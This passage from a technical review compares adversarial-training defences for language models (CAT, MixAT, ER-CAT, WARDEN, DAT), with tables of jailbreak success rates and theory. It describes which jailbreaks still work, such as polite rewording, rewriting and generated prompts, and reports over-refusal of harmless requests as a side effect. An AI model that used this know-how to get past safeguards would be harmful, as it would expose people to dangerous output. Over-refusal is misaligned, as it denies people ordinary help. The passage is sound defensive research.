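| | Llama-2-7B | 42.5 / 5.0% | 0 / 0% | 97.5 / 95.0% |
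| *MixAT* | Zephyr-7B | 85.0 / 12.5% | 97.5 / 55.0% | 98.8 / 50.0% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 47.5 / 7.5% | 67.5 / 70.0% | 98.0 / 48.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0 / 5.0% | 82.5 / 72.5% | 99.2 / 52.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 70.0 / 12.5% | 97.5 / 65.0% | 98.8 / 42.0% |

With 40 requests, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little. But the suffix attack became much less successful on every model. The rewriting attack still succeeded on more than half the requests for five of the eight models.

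The last column differs between the two tests because the harmless requests differ. Xhonneux and colleagues used 40 simple ones, such as a request for a story. *MixAT* used 250 requests from a benchmark designed to detect over-refusal, and CAT models refused about half or more of them, so part of the protection comes from over-refusal. But the models don't refuse everything, since they often still answer rewritten harmful requests.

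The adversarially trained models seem to react partly to how a request is worded. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that most of the harmful requests in the training data are commands. Their trained models tended to refuse commands but accept the same requests when phrased more politely. The clearest case was the R2D2 model, which refused "Tell me a story" but responded to "Could you please tell me a story?".

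The strength of a rewriting attack also depends on how the tester sets it up. Xhonneux and colleagues reported a 10% success rate against their CAT-trained Zephyr-7B, whereas *MixAT* measured 42.5% against the version they released.

The retest gives latent training mixed support. On Llama-3-8B, at least one of seven attacks succeeded on 40% of requests against the released latent model, compared with 82.5% against the CAT model. The latent model also answered more of the harmless requests. But when the researchers retrained the latent model with its public code, at least one attack succeeded on 67.5% of requests.

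The perturbations matter. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and Phi-3-mini with the CAPO loss but no perturbations, the success rate of the suffix attack changed by only 2.5 points. This rules out refusal training alone as the cause of the robustness. As with image networks, the experiment does not show whether the perturbations help by penalising the gradient or by training the model on new inputs.

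On Gemma, training with a single attack step worked about as well as training with ten. In image networks, single-step training can collapse without any sign in the training loss. The test here used a different attack from the one in training, a suffix attack on real text, so such a collapse would probably have been visible.

All these models have downloadable weights and at most 32 billion parameters. Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the compute to train models with 70 billion parameters. The results may not carry over to the frontier models of 2026, which are far more capable and have other safeguards.

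### Embedding distance and meaning

A ball of the usual size around a prompt's embeddings probably contains no other prompt. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that in BERT-tiny, a very small language model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the two closest token embeddings are 0.030 apart in the maximum norm, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. The paper studies radii of 0.001 and 0.002, which are far too small to turn any token into another.

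The radius in CAT is larger, but a rough calculation suggests that it is still too small. If two embeddings have the average length and a cosine similarity of 0.5, the distance between them equals that length, or 20 times a radius of 0.05. One would lie within the other's ball only if their cosine similarity were above 0.998.

If no token has such a close neighbour, the only real prompts in the uncertainty set are the training prompts. A guarantee for every distribution in the set would then cover no new jailbreaks.

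CAT perturbs a prompt's existing embeddings and adds none, so the ball around a prompt also excludes that prompt with a suffix added, at any radius. Inserting "Could you please" at the start of a request shifts every later word to a new position, so the distance compares each word with an unrelated one.

A larger radius would not solve this, because the distance between prompts does not match their difference in meaning. A translated request keeps its purpose but shares hardly any tokens with the original, while "Tell me how to kill a Linux process", one of Xhonneux and colleagues' harmless questions, is only a word or two away from a harmful request. A ball large enough to contain the translation could also contain many harmless requests, and training the model to refuse everything inside it would increase over-refusal.

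Some versions of CAT have no finite radius. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) limits the attack only by its number of steps. The first-order formula, which multiplies the gradient by the radius, then no longer applies, and the true worst case over an unlimited set is not a useful target. Xhonneux and colleagues found that an attack without a distance limit could draw the start of a harmful answer from every model they tested, including those trained with CAT. The strength of the training attack in these versions therefore depends on the number and size of the steps.

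With this version of CAT, a suffix attack on Llama-3-8B succeeded on 4% of 100 requests, down from 39%, and a rewriting attack succeeded on 13%, down from 30%. But natural-looking prompts from a text generator still succeeded on 88%. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues attribute such failures, and those on translated or past-tense requests, to the narrow range of training prompts, and propose generating more.

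A result from *MixAT* supports this diagnosis. Its method keeps the small balls but centres about half of them on rewritten versions of the harmful requests. On Llama-3-8B, the rewriting attack then succeeded on 2.5% of requests, compared with 70% after CAT, but the suffix attack succeeded on 22.5%, compared with 7.5% after CAT. For rewriting attacks, the location of the balls seems to matter more than the perturbations inside them.

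None of this explains why CAT helps against suffixes. It may help because a suffix pushes the model's internal activations in much the same direction as an embedding perturbation does, so training against one also protects against the other. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the continuous attack and its loss under the suffix attack, which fits this explanation. But their reported significance level implies that the correlation comes from only four models, all versions of Gemma.

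### A bound for linear transformers

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) offer the first theory of why training in embedding space could protect against attacks on the input itself. They study a much simpler model than an LLM, a one-layer transformer without the usual nonlinear functions, on a task that allows exact calculation.

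Each prompt contains N examples, each with an input xᵢ and its label yᵢ = ⟨w, xᵢ⟩, followed by one unlabelled query. The weights w differ between prompts, so the model has to infer the rule from the examples to predict the query's label. The model first embeds each input using a matrix W. During training, an adversary moves each example's embedding by up to ε. At test time, a different adversary simulates a suffix attack by moving the last M inputs by up to ρ before the model embeds them.

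The training problem has no convenient solution, so Fu and Wang minimise an upper bound on its loss instead. The resulting model predicts

$$\hat y=\frac1N\,Y X^{\top}W^{\top}\Big(W\,\Gamma\Lambda\,W^{\top}+\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\,\varepsilon^2 I\Big)^{-1}W\Lambda\,x_{\text{query}}$$

Here X and Y hold the example inputs and labels, Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and Γ is close to Λ when the prompt is long. The radius appears only in the ε² term. This term works like the penalty in ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks a linear model's predictions towards zero.

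With a single input feature of variance 1 and a very long prompt, the formula becomes simple. If the embedding multiplies the input by σ, the prediction is the correct answer times

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2}$$

At σ = 1, a radius of 1 halves the prediction, while a radius of 0.05 shrinks it by only 0.25%. The effect of an attack on the examples shrinks by the same factor as the useful signal.

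Fu and Wang then bound the model's error under the test-time attack:

$$\text{error}\ \le\ O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The bound falls as the training radius ε grows, and Fu and Wang attribute CAT's success to this.

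The result holds for any ρ, so the attack does not have to fit inside the training ball. This matters for text because, if tokens are represented as one-hot vectors, swapping one for another moves the input by √2, however small ε is.

The explanation has a serious weakness, because the error can rise while its upper bound falls. In the one-feature example with no attack on the prompt, the average squared error rises from 0 to 1 as ε goes from zero to infinity, because the prediction shrinks to zero. The corresponding expression in the proof falls from 2 to 1, because the proof drops the term through which accurate predictions reduce the error. The bound is therefore lowest for a model that ignores the prompt and always predicts zero.

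### From the bound to an explicit penalty

The singular values suggest another way to reduce the bound, which is to make the large ones smaller and the small ones larger. Fu and Wang's method, embedding-regularised CAT (ER-CAT), adds a penalty on their spread around the mean σ̄:

$$\text{CAT loss}\;+\;\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

Ignoring the attack factor and assuming a negligible radius, the fraction in the bound is (81 + 1)/1 = 82 for singular values of 3 and 1, and (16 + 16)/16 = 2 when both values are 2. The penalty falls from 2β in the first case to zero in the second.

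This penalty differs from the operator-norm penalties on image classifiers, which limit how far the network's output can change. ER-CAT allows a large gain as long as it is the same in every direction, so singular values of 20 and 20 also incur no penalty. The penalty depends only on the embedding matrix, not on how the rest of the network behaves near the training prompts. Fu and Wang add it to the adversarial training because it improves their bound, not because the uncertainty set implies it.

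They tested the method on six models with 100 harmful requests, trying each attack prompt five times and averaging. The usefulness score is the rate at which a judge, another language model, prefers the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, after a correction for length. Each cell gives the original model, CAT and ER-CAT:

| Model | Suffix attack success | Rewriting attack success | Usefulness score |
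|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4% | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0% | 76.86 / 36.66 / 65.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6% | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2% | 90.96 / 15.76 / 29.09 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6% | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6% | 86.70 / 67.51 / 65.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4% | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8% | 85.99 / 45.71 / 29.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8% | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6% | 91.14 / 77.07 / 74.06 |
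| Gemma-2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0% | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6% | 63.96 / 41.75 / 40.37 |

CAT does much better against rewriting here than in the earlier tests, but it also badly damages some of the models. Mistral's usefulness score falls from 91 to 16, and a model that answers ordinary requests poorly may answer harmful requests poorly too. Fu and Wang also trained the embedding layer and used their own implementations of the attacks, so their success rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

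ER-CAT's clearest gain is on Llama-2. The success rate fell for all six attacks that Fu and Wang tried, including from 23.6% to 15.6% for the suffix attack in the table, and usefulness fell by less than two points. On Vicuna, usefulness rose from 36.66 to 65.13, but the rewriting attack succeeded about twice as often. It succeeded at least once in five attempts on 30% of requests against Vicuna with ER-CAT and on 14% with CAT. On Llama-3.1, usefulness fell by 16 points with little change in robustness, and the success rate of a second suffix attack rose from 4.4% to 9.0%.

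### Whether the penalty caused the gains

Fu and Wang also weighted the loss on harmful requests differently in the two methods, using 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT. One would expect a lower weight to make a model more useful and less robust even without a new penalty, which is the pattern on Vicuna and Mistral. Training CAT with a weight of 0.1 would separate the two changes, but the published comparison does not include that run.

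The tests of penalty strength add to the doubt, because neither robustness nor usefulness followed a clear trend when Fu and Wang varied β from 0.2 to 1.0 on Vicuna and Qwen. They suggest that their optimiser, AdamW, cancels much of the effect because it rescales each parameter's gradient. This could be true of the embedding matrix if the penalty dominates its gradient. But the penalty has no direct gradient for the attention layers, which training also updates, whereas the weight on the harmful requests affects both the embedding matrix and the attention layers.

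The same tests show roughly how noisy the results are. On Vicuna, the suffix attack succeeded on 16.4% of attempts at β = 0.5, 30.0% at 0.6 and 17.0% at 0.8. Such jumps between neighbouring settings are larger than any difference between CAT and ER-CAT on that attack. Usefulness is also sensitive to details of the loss. Changing only the thresholds in CAT raised Vicuna's score from 23.60 to 36.66.

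The penalty changed the network somewhat as intended. Compared with CAT, ER-CAT lowered the largest singular value, raised the smallest and reduced the spread of the singular values, while their mean changed by less than 2%. Fu and Wang acknowledge that the reduction in spread may have been too small.

The results on Llama-2 remain the best evidence for the penalty, since a lower weight on harmful requests should not make a model more robust. The pattern on Qwen is similar but weaker, as four of the six attacks succeeded less often and usefulness was three points lower. Fu and Wang also trained both models in their penalty tests at several radii. On Qwen, ER-CAT was usually more robust than CAT at radii above 0.02, and on Vicuna it kept its usefulness better as the radius grew. However, these comparisons seem to use the same unequal loss weights, so we cannot tell from them how much of the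 difference comes from the singular values.

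## Reweighting the hardest jailbreak examples

Giving extra weight to the harmful requests that a language model handles worst can make it refuse more jailbreaks. But in the main test of this idea, the largest gains came where the original training had protected the model poorly, and no measurement shows that a smaller spread of losses caused those gains.

CAT and CAPO perturb the embeddings of each harmful request and then average the resulting losses. WARDEN (Zhang and colleagues) keeps these perturbations but replaces the average with the worst-case weighted average over a KL ball. The adversary can therefore move each request within its own embedding ball and also choose which requests get the most weight.

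### The combined penalty

Let Lᵢ be the loss on the i-th perturbed request in a batch of B. WARDEN minimises

$$\min_{\tau\ge\kappa}\left\{(\tau-\kappa)\,r+\tau\log\left(\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{L_i/\tau}\right)\right\}$$

This is the log-sum-exp formula for a KL ball of radius r, except that the temperature τ cannot fall below κ. The adversary's objective includes a penalty of κ per unit of KL divergence, which sets this minimum and keeps the calculation stable.

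For a small radius, the objective is about

$$\bar L+\sqrt{2r}\;s-\kappa r$$

where L̄ is the mean adversarial loss and s its standard deviation. In the best CAPO version of WARDEN for Mistral-7B, r and κ are both 0.1, so the penalty is about 0.45 standard deviations minus 0.01. If s falls below κ√(2r), which is 0.045 here, the temperature stays at κ and the penalty becomes s²/(2κ). The weights then become more equal as the losses converge, so the reweighting fades as the model approaches interpolation.

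The two parts of the set also interact. Let ℓᵢ be the loss before the attack and gᵢ the rate at which the attack raises it per unit of the embedding radius ε. Leaving out κ, the objective is about

$$\bar\ell+\sqrt{2r}\;s_\ell+\varepsilon\sum_i q_i\,g_i$$

where s_ℓ is the standard deviation of the ℓᵢ and the qᵢ are the worst-case weights. Reweighting therefore adds a variance penalty and also concentrates the gradient penalty on requests that already have a high loss.

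### Weights within a batch

WARDEN computes the worst case separately for each batch. In the set-up of Xhonneux and colleagues, which WARDEN inherits, a CAT batch has 8 harmful requests among 64 examples, while all 64 examples in a CAPO batch are harmful. Suppose one request has a higher loss than the others, which all have the same loss. If the temperature stays above its floor, the weight on the hard request depends only on the batch size and the radius:

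| KL radius | Weight in a batch of 8 | Weight in a batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.05 | 24% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 34% |

Zhang and colleagues chose radii between 0.05 and 0.8, depending on the model and method. The same radius can multiply a request's weight by a much larger factor in a CAPO batch than in a CAT batch.

Splitting the data into batches also weakens the penalty. With 64 requests, one of them hard, and a radius of 0.1, an adversary that reweights all 64 together gives the hard one 9.7% of the total weight. If training uses eight batches of 8, seven contain no hard request to upweight, and the hard request gets 29% of the weight in its own batch, or 3.7% of the total. The average of the batch worst cases can never exceed the worst case over the whole dataset.

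### Results on four models

Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with 40 harmful behaviours, so one behaviour is 2.5 percentage points for a single attack. They averaged success rates over plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, a genetic search for natural-looking prompts and a suffix attack. One version of WARDEN learns the temperature gradually alongside the model, and the other solves for the best temperature in every batch. The table compares both with the method they modify:

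| Model and method | Average attack success: original / learned / solved | Simple harmless requests answered: original / learned / solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.12 / 38.63 / 20.63% | 97.5 / 95 / 95% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.00 / 5.62 / 5.75% | 100 / 95 / 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.62 / 19.75 / 12.13% | 97.5 / 55 / 47.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.50 / 3.88 / 6.25% | 90 / 100 / 97.5% |
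| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 1.25 / 0 / – | 97.5 / 100 / – |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0 / 0.25 / 0.13% | 85 / 97.5 / 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.63 / 7.75 / 6.50% | 97.5 / 97.5 / 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.25 / 0 / 4.50% | 100 / 65 / 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 3.13 / 1.25 / – | 90 / 100 / – |

The clearest gain is on Mistral with CAPO, where solving for the temperature more than halved average attack success with little change in harmless answers. But the starting point was poor, since after ordinary CAPO training Mistral still complied with 27 of the 40 harmful requests when they were undisguised, compared with 32 before training. Xhonneux and colleagues list full CAPO settings only for two smaller models, and their appendix has the placeholder "X" for Mistral's β. A better-tuned CAPO might therefore have left less to improve. Ordinary CAT also has an attack success rate of 10.00% on Mistral,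 about half that of the best CAPO version of WARDEN.

On Zephyr with CAPO, average attack success fell from 22.62% to 12.13%, but the model answered only 19 of the 40 harmless requests, down from 39. Much of the apparent protection may therefore be over-refusal. The learned version on Llama-3 has the same problem, since no attacks succeeded but the model answered only 65% of harmless requests.

Reweighting had the opposite effect on Llama-2 with CAPO, where harmless answers rose from 85% to 97.5%. This may be because CAPO's loss penalises the shift towards refusal, h, equally for exceeding its target and for falling short of it. With β = 0.25, the target is 2, so requests with h = −1 and h = 5 both have a loss of 9. The adversary gives them the same weight, so the "hardest" examples can include requests where the model already prefers the refusal far more than the target requires.

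The gains over CAT are smaller, and most are less than the difference between two CAT versions of Llama-3. The released version had an average attack success of 1.25%, while the one that Zhang and colleagues retrained had 6.25%. On Llama-2, their retrained CAT model gave almost no protection for reweighting to improve on. The suffix attack succeeded 32.5% of the time both before and after CAT training, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues had measured a large fall.

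Reweighting may also help CAT by strengthening safety training overall. CAT makes the loss almost flat on requests that the model already refuses firmly, so these contribute little to the gradient. Moving weight from them to harder requests therefore increases the total influence of harmful requests relative to ordinary conversations. A larger fixed weight on all harmful requests might have a similar effect, but Zhang and colleagues kept that weight unchanged.

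### Radius and temperature

Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral with CAPO at different radii. Average attack success was lowest near a radius of 0.1 and rose at larger values, while usefulness changed little. They suggest that a large radius concentrates training on too few examples. The variance penalty alone does not predict a best radius, because it grows with √r.

The method of setting the temperature mattered more. Average attack success was 20.6% when the temperature was solved for in each batch, 36.9% when it was learned from a starting value of 5, and 53.6% when it was fixed at 5. (Both values of 5 omit the small constant κ.) The fixed temperature therefore did worse than uniform averaging, which gave 44.12%.

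A fixed temperature can produce very different weights at different stages of training. Suppose that early on, one request has h = −8 and another h = 1, so their losses are 100 and 1. At a temperature of 5, the first gets about 400 million times the weight of the second. Later, when all the losses lie between 0 and 1, no request gets more than 1.22 times the weight of another. Training could start with almost all the weight on one request per batch and end close to uniform averaging. If the losses start that far apart, this could explain why the fixed temperature did worse than no reweighting.

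Solving for the temperature avoids this, because the temperature falls as the spread of the losses falls. Zhang and colleagues observed such a fall and describe it as a move towards sharper reweighting. But while the temperature is above its floor, the KL divergence of the weights from uniform stays equal to the radius. The temperature may therefore have fallen because the losses moved closer together, without the weights becoming more unequal.

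The gap between the learned and fixed versions is harder to explain, because the learned temperature could hardly have changed. The slope of the objective with respect to the temperature is r minus the current KL divergence of the weights. In a CAPO batch, that divergence is at most log 64, about 4.16. With the published learning rate of 0.001 and the 360 updates of the original CAPO, the temperature could have fallen by less than 0.04 or risen by at most 1.5. With an adaptive optimiser, it could have changed by roughly 0.4 in either direction.

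If the ablation used these settings, two nearly identical objectives gave results about 17 points apart. This suggests that results vary a lot between training runs, perhaps enough to account for much of the 23.5-point gain on Mistral. The small test adds uncertainty, since a success rate near 50% on 40 behaviours has a standard error of about 8 points for each attack.

The results therefore fit the variance account only loosely. That account predicts larger gains where losses still vary widely between requests, and the gains were largest where many attacks still succeeded. A more direct test would check whether WARDEN reduces the standard deviation of adversarial losses on held-out requests, and would repeat the training with several random seeds. Zhang and colleagues report the temperature and training loss over time, but these don't show whether the standard deviation falls on held-out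 requests or whether the results hold across seeds.

### Attacks outside the training data

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting known hard examples does not guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues distinguish between the error caused by poor coverage of real prompts and the error in finding the worst perturbation near each prompt. Reweighting does not fix the coverage error because it adds no prompts.

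The tests also leave out the rewriting attack from the earlier CAT experiments, so the averages do not show whether WARDEN helps against the kind of attack that CAT handles worst. The results for MixAT, which adds rewritten requests to the training data, suggest that the choice of prompts matters at least as much as their weights. On Zephyr, MixAT without reweighting had an average attack success rate of 1.25%, lower than either version of WARDEN built on CAT.

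### One budget for moving and reweighting

WARDEN gives its adversary separate limits for moving requests and for reweighting them. An earlier family of methods for image classifiers, ARMOR_D, uses a single limit for both. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, define the distance from the training data to another distribution by the cheapest route in two steps. The adversary first reweights the examples, at a cost equal to the divergence D, and then moves them, at a transport cost c. The uncertainty set contains every distribution with a total cost of at most r. With KL divergence, the worst-case loss is

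$$\min_{\lambda>0}\left\{\lambda r+\lambda\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(\frac1\lambda\,\sup_z\big[\ell(z)-\lambda\,c(z_i,z)\big]\right)\right)\right\}$$

The inner maximum finds the best place to move each example, and the log-sum-exp then reweights the results. The same multiplier λ prices both.

For a smooth loss, a small budget and a transport cost equal to squared distance, expanding this formula gives a simple combined penalty:

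$$\sqrt{r\,\big(G^2+2s^2\big)}$$

Here G is the root-mean-square size of the input gradient and s is the standard deviation of the losses. The penalty reduces to the gradient penalty of a 2-Wasserstein ball of radius √r when the losses don't vary, and to the variance penalty of a KL ball when the gradient is zero. If moving the examples alone would raise the loss by 0.3 and reweighting them alone would raise it by 0.4, an adversary that does both raises it by 0.5, not 0.7, because it must divide the budget between them.

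If perturbations inside a norm ball use none of the budget and those outside it are not allowed, the whole budget goes to reweighting, and only the norm ball limits the perturbation. The formula then becomes the KL worst case over the adversarial losses, which is WARDEN's objective without κ. This match is unsurprising, since Jeremiah Birrell worked on both methods.

The combined set can contain distributions that neither pure set allows within a realistic budget. Its distributions can include new inputs, as those in a Wasserstein ball can, and can also shift weight between distant groups of examples, which transport alone could do only with a very large budget. Birrell and Ebrahimi prove that the set approaches a divergence ball as the transport cost grows, and a transport set as the transport cost and the budget shrink in proportion. A developer who tunes the scale of the transport cost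 therefore also tries something close to each pure set.

### Tests on image classifiers

Birrell and Ebrahimi added reweighting to three existing forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. TRADES and MART both use a fixed perturbation limit and penalise differences between predictions on clean and perturbed images. UDR, the third, allows a perturbation to leave the ball at a price. Each comparison below keeps the transport cost the same and adds KL or a related divergence:

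| Training | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack: without / with reweighting | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDR | 48.4 / 48.6% | 81.7 / 80.3% | 41.9 / 43.8% | 73.5 / 70.5% |
| TRADES | 49.1 / 51.8% | 80.8 / 80.8% | 46.7 / 49.9% | 68.1 / 67.1% |
| MART | 48.2 / 50.6% | 81.9 / 81.0% | 44.8 / 50.2% | 68.1 / 65.5% |

Accuracy under attack rose in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 5.4 points. Accuracy on clean images fell in five of them, by up to 3 points. The best case is TRADES on CIFAR-10, which gained 2.7 points under attack with no loss on clean images.

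These gains are more consistent than WARDEN's, and the tests use thousands of images instead of 40 requests. However, Birrell and Ebrahimi took the TRADES and MART baselines from earlier work instead of retraining them, so differences in implementation may explain part of the improvement. Over the versions of TRADES and MART that also use UDR's softer limit, the largest gains under AutoAttack are 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100.

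Reweighting might also help by reducing overfitting. In adversarial training, accuracy on perturbed test images often falls late in training while accuracy on perturbed training images keeps rising. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, address this with another uncertainty set that combines norm-ball perturbations with a KL ball. The KL ball is meant to cover sampling error, and it takes the divergence in the opposite direction from WARDEN's. The set can also allow for a share of corrupted training examples.

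They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and measured the error under attack:

| Training | Error at the end | Lowest error during training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 53.9% | 46.8% |
| PGD with early stopping | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| TRADES | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| Perturbation and KL reweighting | 49.6% | 47.8% |

Reweighting reduced the late rise in error from about 7 points to 1.8, but stopping ordinary PGD training early gave a lower error than the reweighted network ever reached. Bennouna and colleagues argue that early stopping may be unstable in practice because the error changes steeply around its lowest point. Still, this experiment gives a developer with a good validation set little reason to prefer reweighting.

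### Guarantees for combined sets

A combined set needs a different statistical analysis from a Wasserstein ball, because the adversary can move weight towards a class that is rare in the sample. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, prove that the lowest robust loss on a sample is, with high probability, close to that on the population, and that a model with nearly the lowest robust loss on the sample is nearly optimal for the population. The error terms shrink as the sample grows, under suitable conditions on the class of models, and do not grow when the radius is small. The result therefore suits a radius fixed to cover a distribution shift, unlike results that need the radius to shrink.

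The theorem for combined sets assumes a bounded loss that changes at a limited rate with the input, and a finite set of labels. The sample must also contain enough examples of every label, since any of them might be the one with the highest loss. This adds a failure probability for each label y of

$$e^{-2n(p_y-p_0)^2}$$

where p_y is the label's share of the population and p₀ is a threshold below the share of the rarest label. If a label makes up 1% of the population and the threshold is 0.5%, this term is 0.61 with 10,000 examples and 0.007 with 100,000. Lowering the threshold reduces this term but weakens other parts of the bound.

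The combined theorem requires every move that keeps the label to have a finite cost. It therefore covers soft limits, where a perturbation may leave the ball but incurs a penalty, but not the hard limits in WARDEN or in the TRADES and MART versions of ARMOR_D. Birrell and Shen do cover hard limits when the adversary moves examples without reweighting them. Language models raise a further difficulty because WARDEN pairs each harmful request with its own harmful answer. If each pair of answers counts as a label, most labels may appear only once in the training data.

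## Training on generated prompts beyond the fixed dataset

Training a language model on many generated wordings of each harmful request makes it refuse natural-sounding jailbreaks that training on embedding perturbations alone does little to stop. The protection is strong against new prompts from the same kind of generator but much weaker against requests that a different model has rewritten.

Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), by Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, perturbs embeddings as CAT does, but around a much more varied set of prompts. In DRO terms, DAT moves the centre of the uncertainty set to new prompts. Neither a larger radius nor the reweighting used by Zhang and colleagues does this.

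### Coverage error and perturbation error

Let R_real be the average worst-case loss near the harmful prompts that people really send, and R_train the same average over the training prompts. The search for the worst perturbation may stop short, so training sees only a lower value, R_found. The gap between the loss that matters and the loss that training sees has two parts:

$$R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{found}}=\underbrace{(R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{train}})}_{\text{coverage error}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{train}}-R_{\text{found}})}_{\text{perturbation error}}$$

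Suppose 40% of real harmful prompts are commands and 60% use other wordings, but the training set contains only commands. After training, the worst-case loss averages 0.10 near commands and 2.0 near the other prompts, and the search finds perturbations with an average loss of 0.08. Then R_real is 1.24, and a perfect search would remove the perturbation error of 0.02 but not the coverage error of 1.14.

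Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues argue that most adversarial training for language models addresses the perturbation error and neglects the coverage error. *MixAT* had already observed that continuous perturbations do not always capture the weaknesses that attacks on real text exploit.

### A generator for training prompts

DAT reduces the coverage error with a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it token by token. The model represents prompts and answers jointly, so it can supply many differently worded prompts for the same harmful subject. Robey's learned models of snow and contrast similarly supply varied images.

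For each harmful behaviour in the training data, DAT uses 16 generated prompts, selected for how likely an undefended model is to answer them harmfully. It then applies the embedding attack to each prompt and trains the model to refuse.

If the embedding attack had a small radius ε, the objective would be approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[\ell(x)\big]+\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_*\big]$$

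where G is the distribution of generated prompts. This is the usual gradient penalty, applied in new places. But DAT, like the version of CAT that Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues tested, puts no effective limit on distance and relies on the number of attack steps (20 for Llama-3-8B and 40 for Qwen2.5-14B), so the small-ball equivalence does not describe it.

### What the theorem guarantees

Their theorem concerns only the coverage error. Let R_gen be the average worst-case loss over generated prompts, and assume that the loss always lies between −M and M, which a developer can ensure by clipping it. For each harmful answer, compare the true distribution of prompts that lead to it with the generator's distribution, using total variation distance. If v is an upper bound on the average of these distances, then for every model θ

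$$\big|R_{\text{real}}(\theta)-R_{\text{gen}}(\theta)\big|\le 2Mv$$

If two distributions are at total variation distance v, the averages of any function between −M and M under them differ by at most 2Mv. Applying this bound to the prompts for each harmful answer, then averaging over the answers, proves the result.

In DRO terms, the bound applies to a total variation ball of radius v around the distribution of generated prompts, which contains the distribution of real prompts. The worst-case expected loss over this ball exceeds the expected loss on generated prompts by at most v times the range of the loss, which is 2M here. Unlike distributions in a KL ball, those in this ball can include prompts the generator never produces. But the extra term, 2Mv, is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect which model training selects, and any benefit must come from the generated prompts themselves.

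The size of v is unknown because nobody has the true distribution of harmful prompts. If 30% of real prompts are of a kind the generator never produces, v is at least 0.3. With M = 1, the bound allows a gap of 0.6 on a loss whose range is 2.

The theorem also assumes an average over everything the generator produces, while in the experiments DAT keeps a small, deliberately selected subset. Choosing 16 prompts from 1,000 and weighting them equally is a reweighting with a KL divergence of log 62.5, or about 4.1. DAT thus combines new prompts with severe reweighting, although the selection depends on an undefended model rather than the current losses.

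The missing radius is also a problem because the theorem is useful only when the perturbations have an effective limit. If an attack without a distance limit can push the loss to M at every prompt, R_real and R_gen both equal M, however poor the generator is.

A model with a low average loss can still have a high attack success rate, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works. If each of 1,024 prompts had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 64% of the time.

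### A test of the two ingredients

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-3-8B to separate the effect of the generated prompts from that of the perturbations: one with CAT, one on generated prompts without perturbations, and one with both. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded at least once. "Any attack" also counts repeated sampling of the plain request. The last column gives the share of prompts each model answered in XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

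| Training | Optimised suffix | Rewriting | Random edits | Generated prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Perturbations only (CAT) | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Both (DAT) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |

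Used alone, perturbations and training on generated prompts each leave 88% of requests open to at least one attack. Perturbations stop suffixes and random edits such as scrambled words but do little against generated prompts, while training on generated prompts has nearly the reverse effect. Combining them defends against both kinds of attack and lowers the share of requests open to at least one attack to 36%. On corrupted photographs, by contrast, augmentation alone provided most of the gain and the gradient penalty added little.

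The combination is not the best defence against every attack. Generated prompts succeed on 32% of requests against DAT and 23% against the model trained without perturbations. The suffix attack succeeds on 8% against DAT and 4% against CAT. With about 100 requests, these differences could be due to chance, or they could mean that the two kinds of training interfere slightly with each other.

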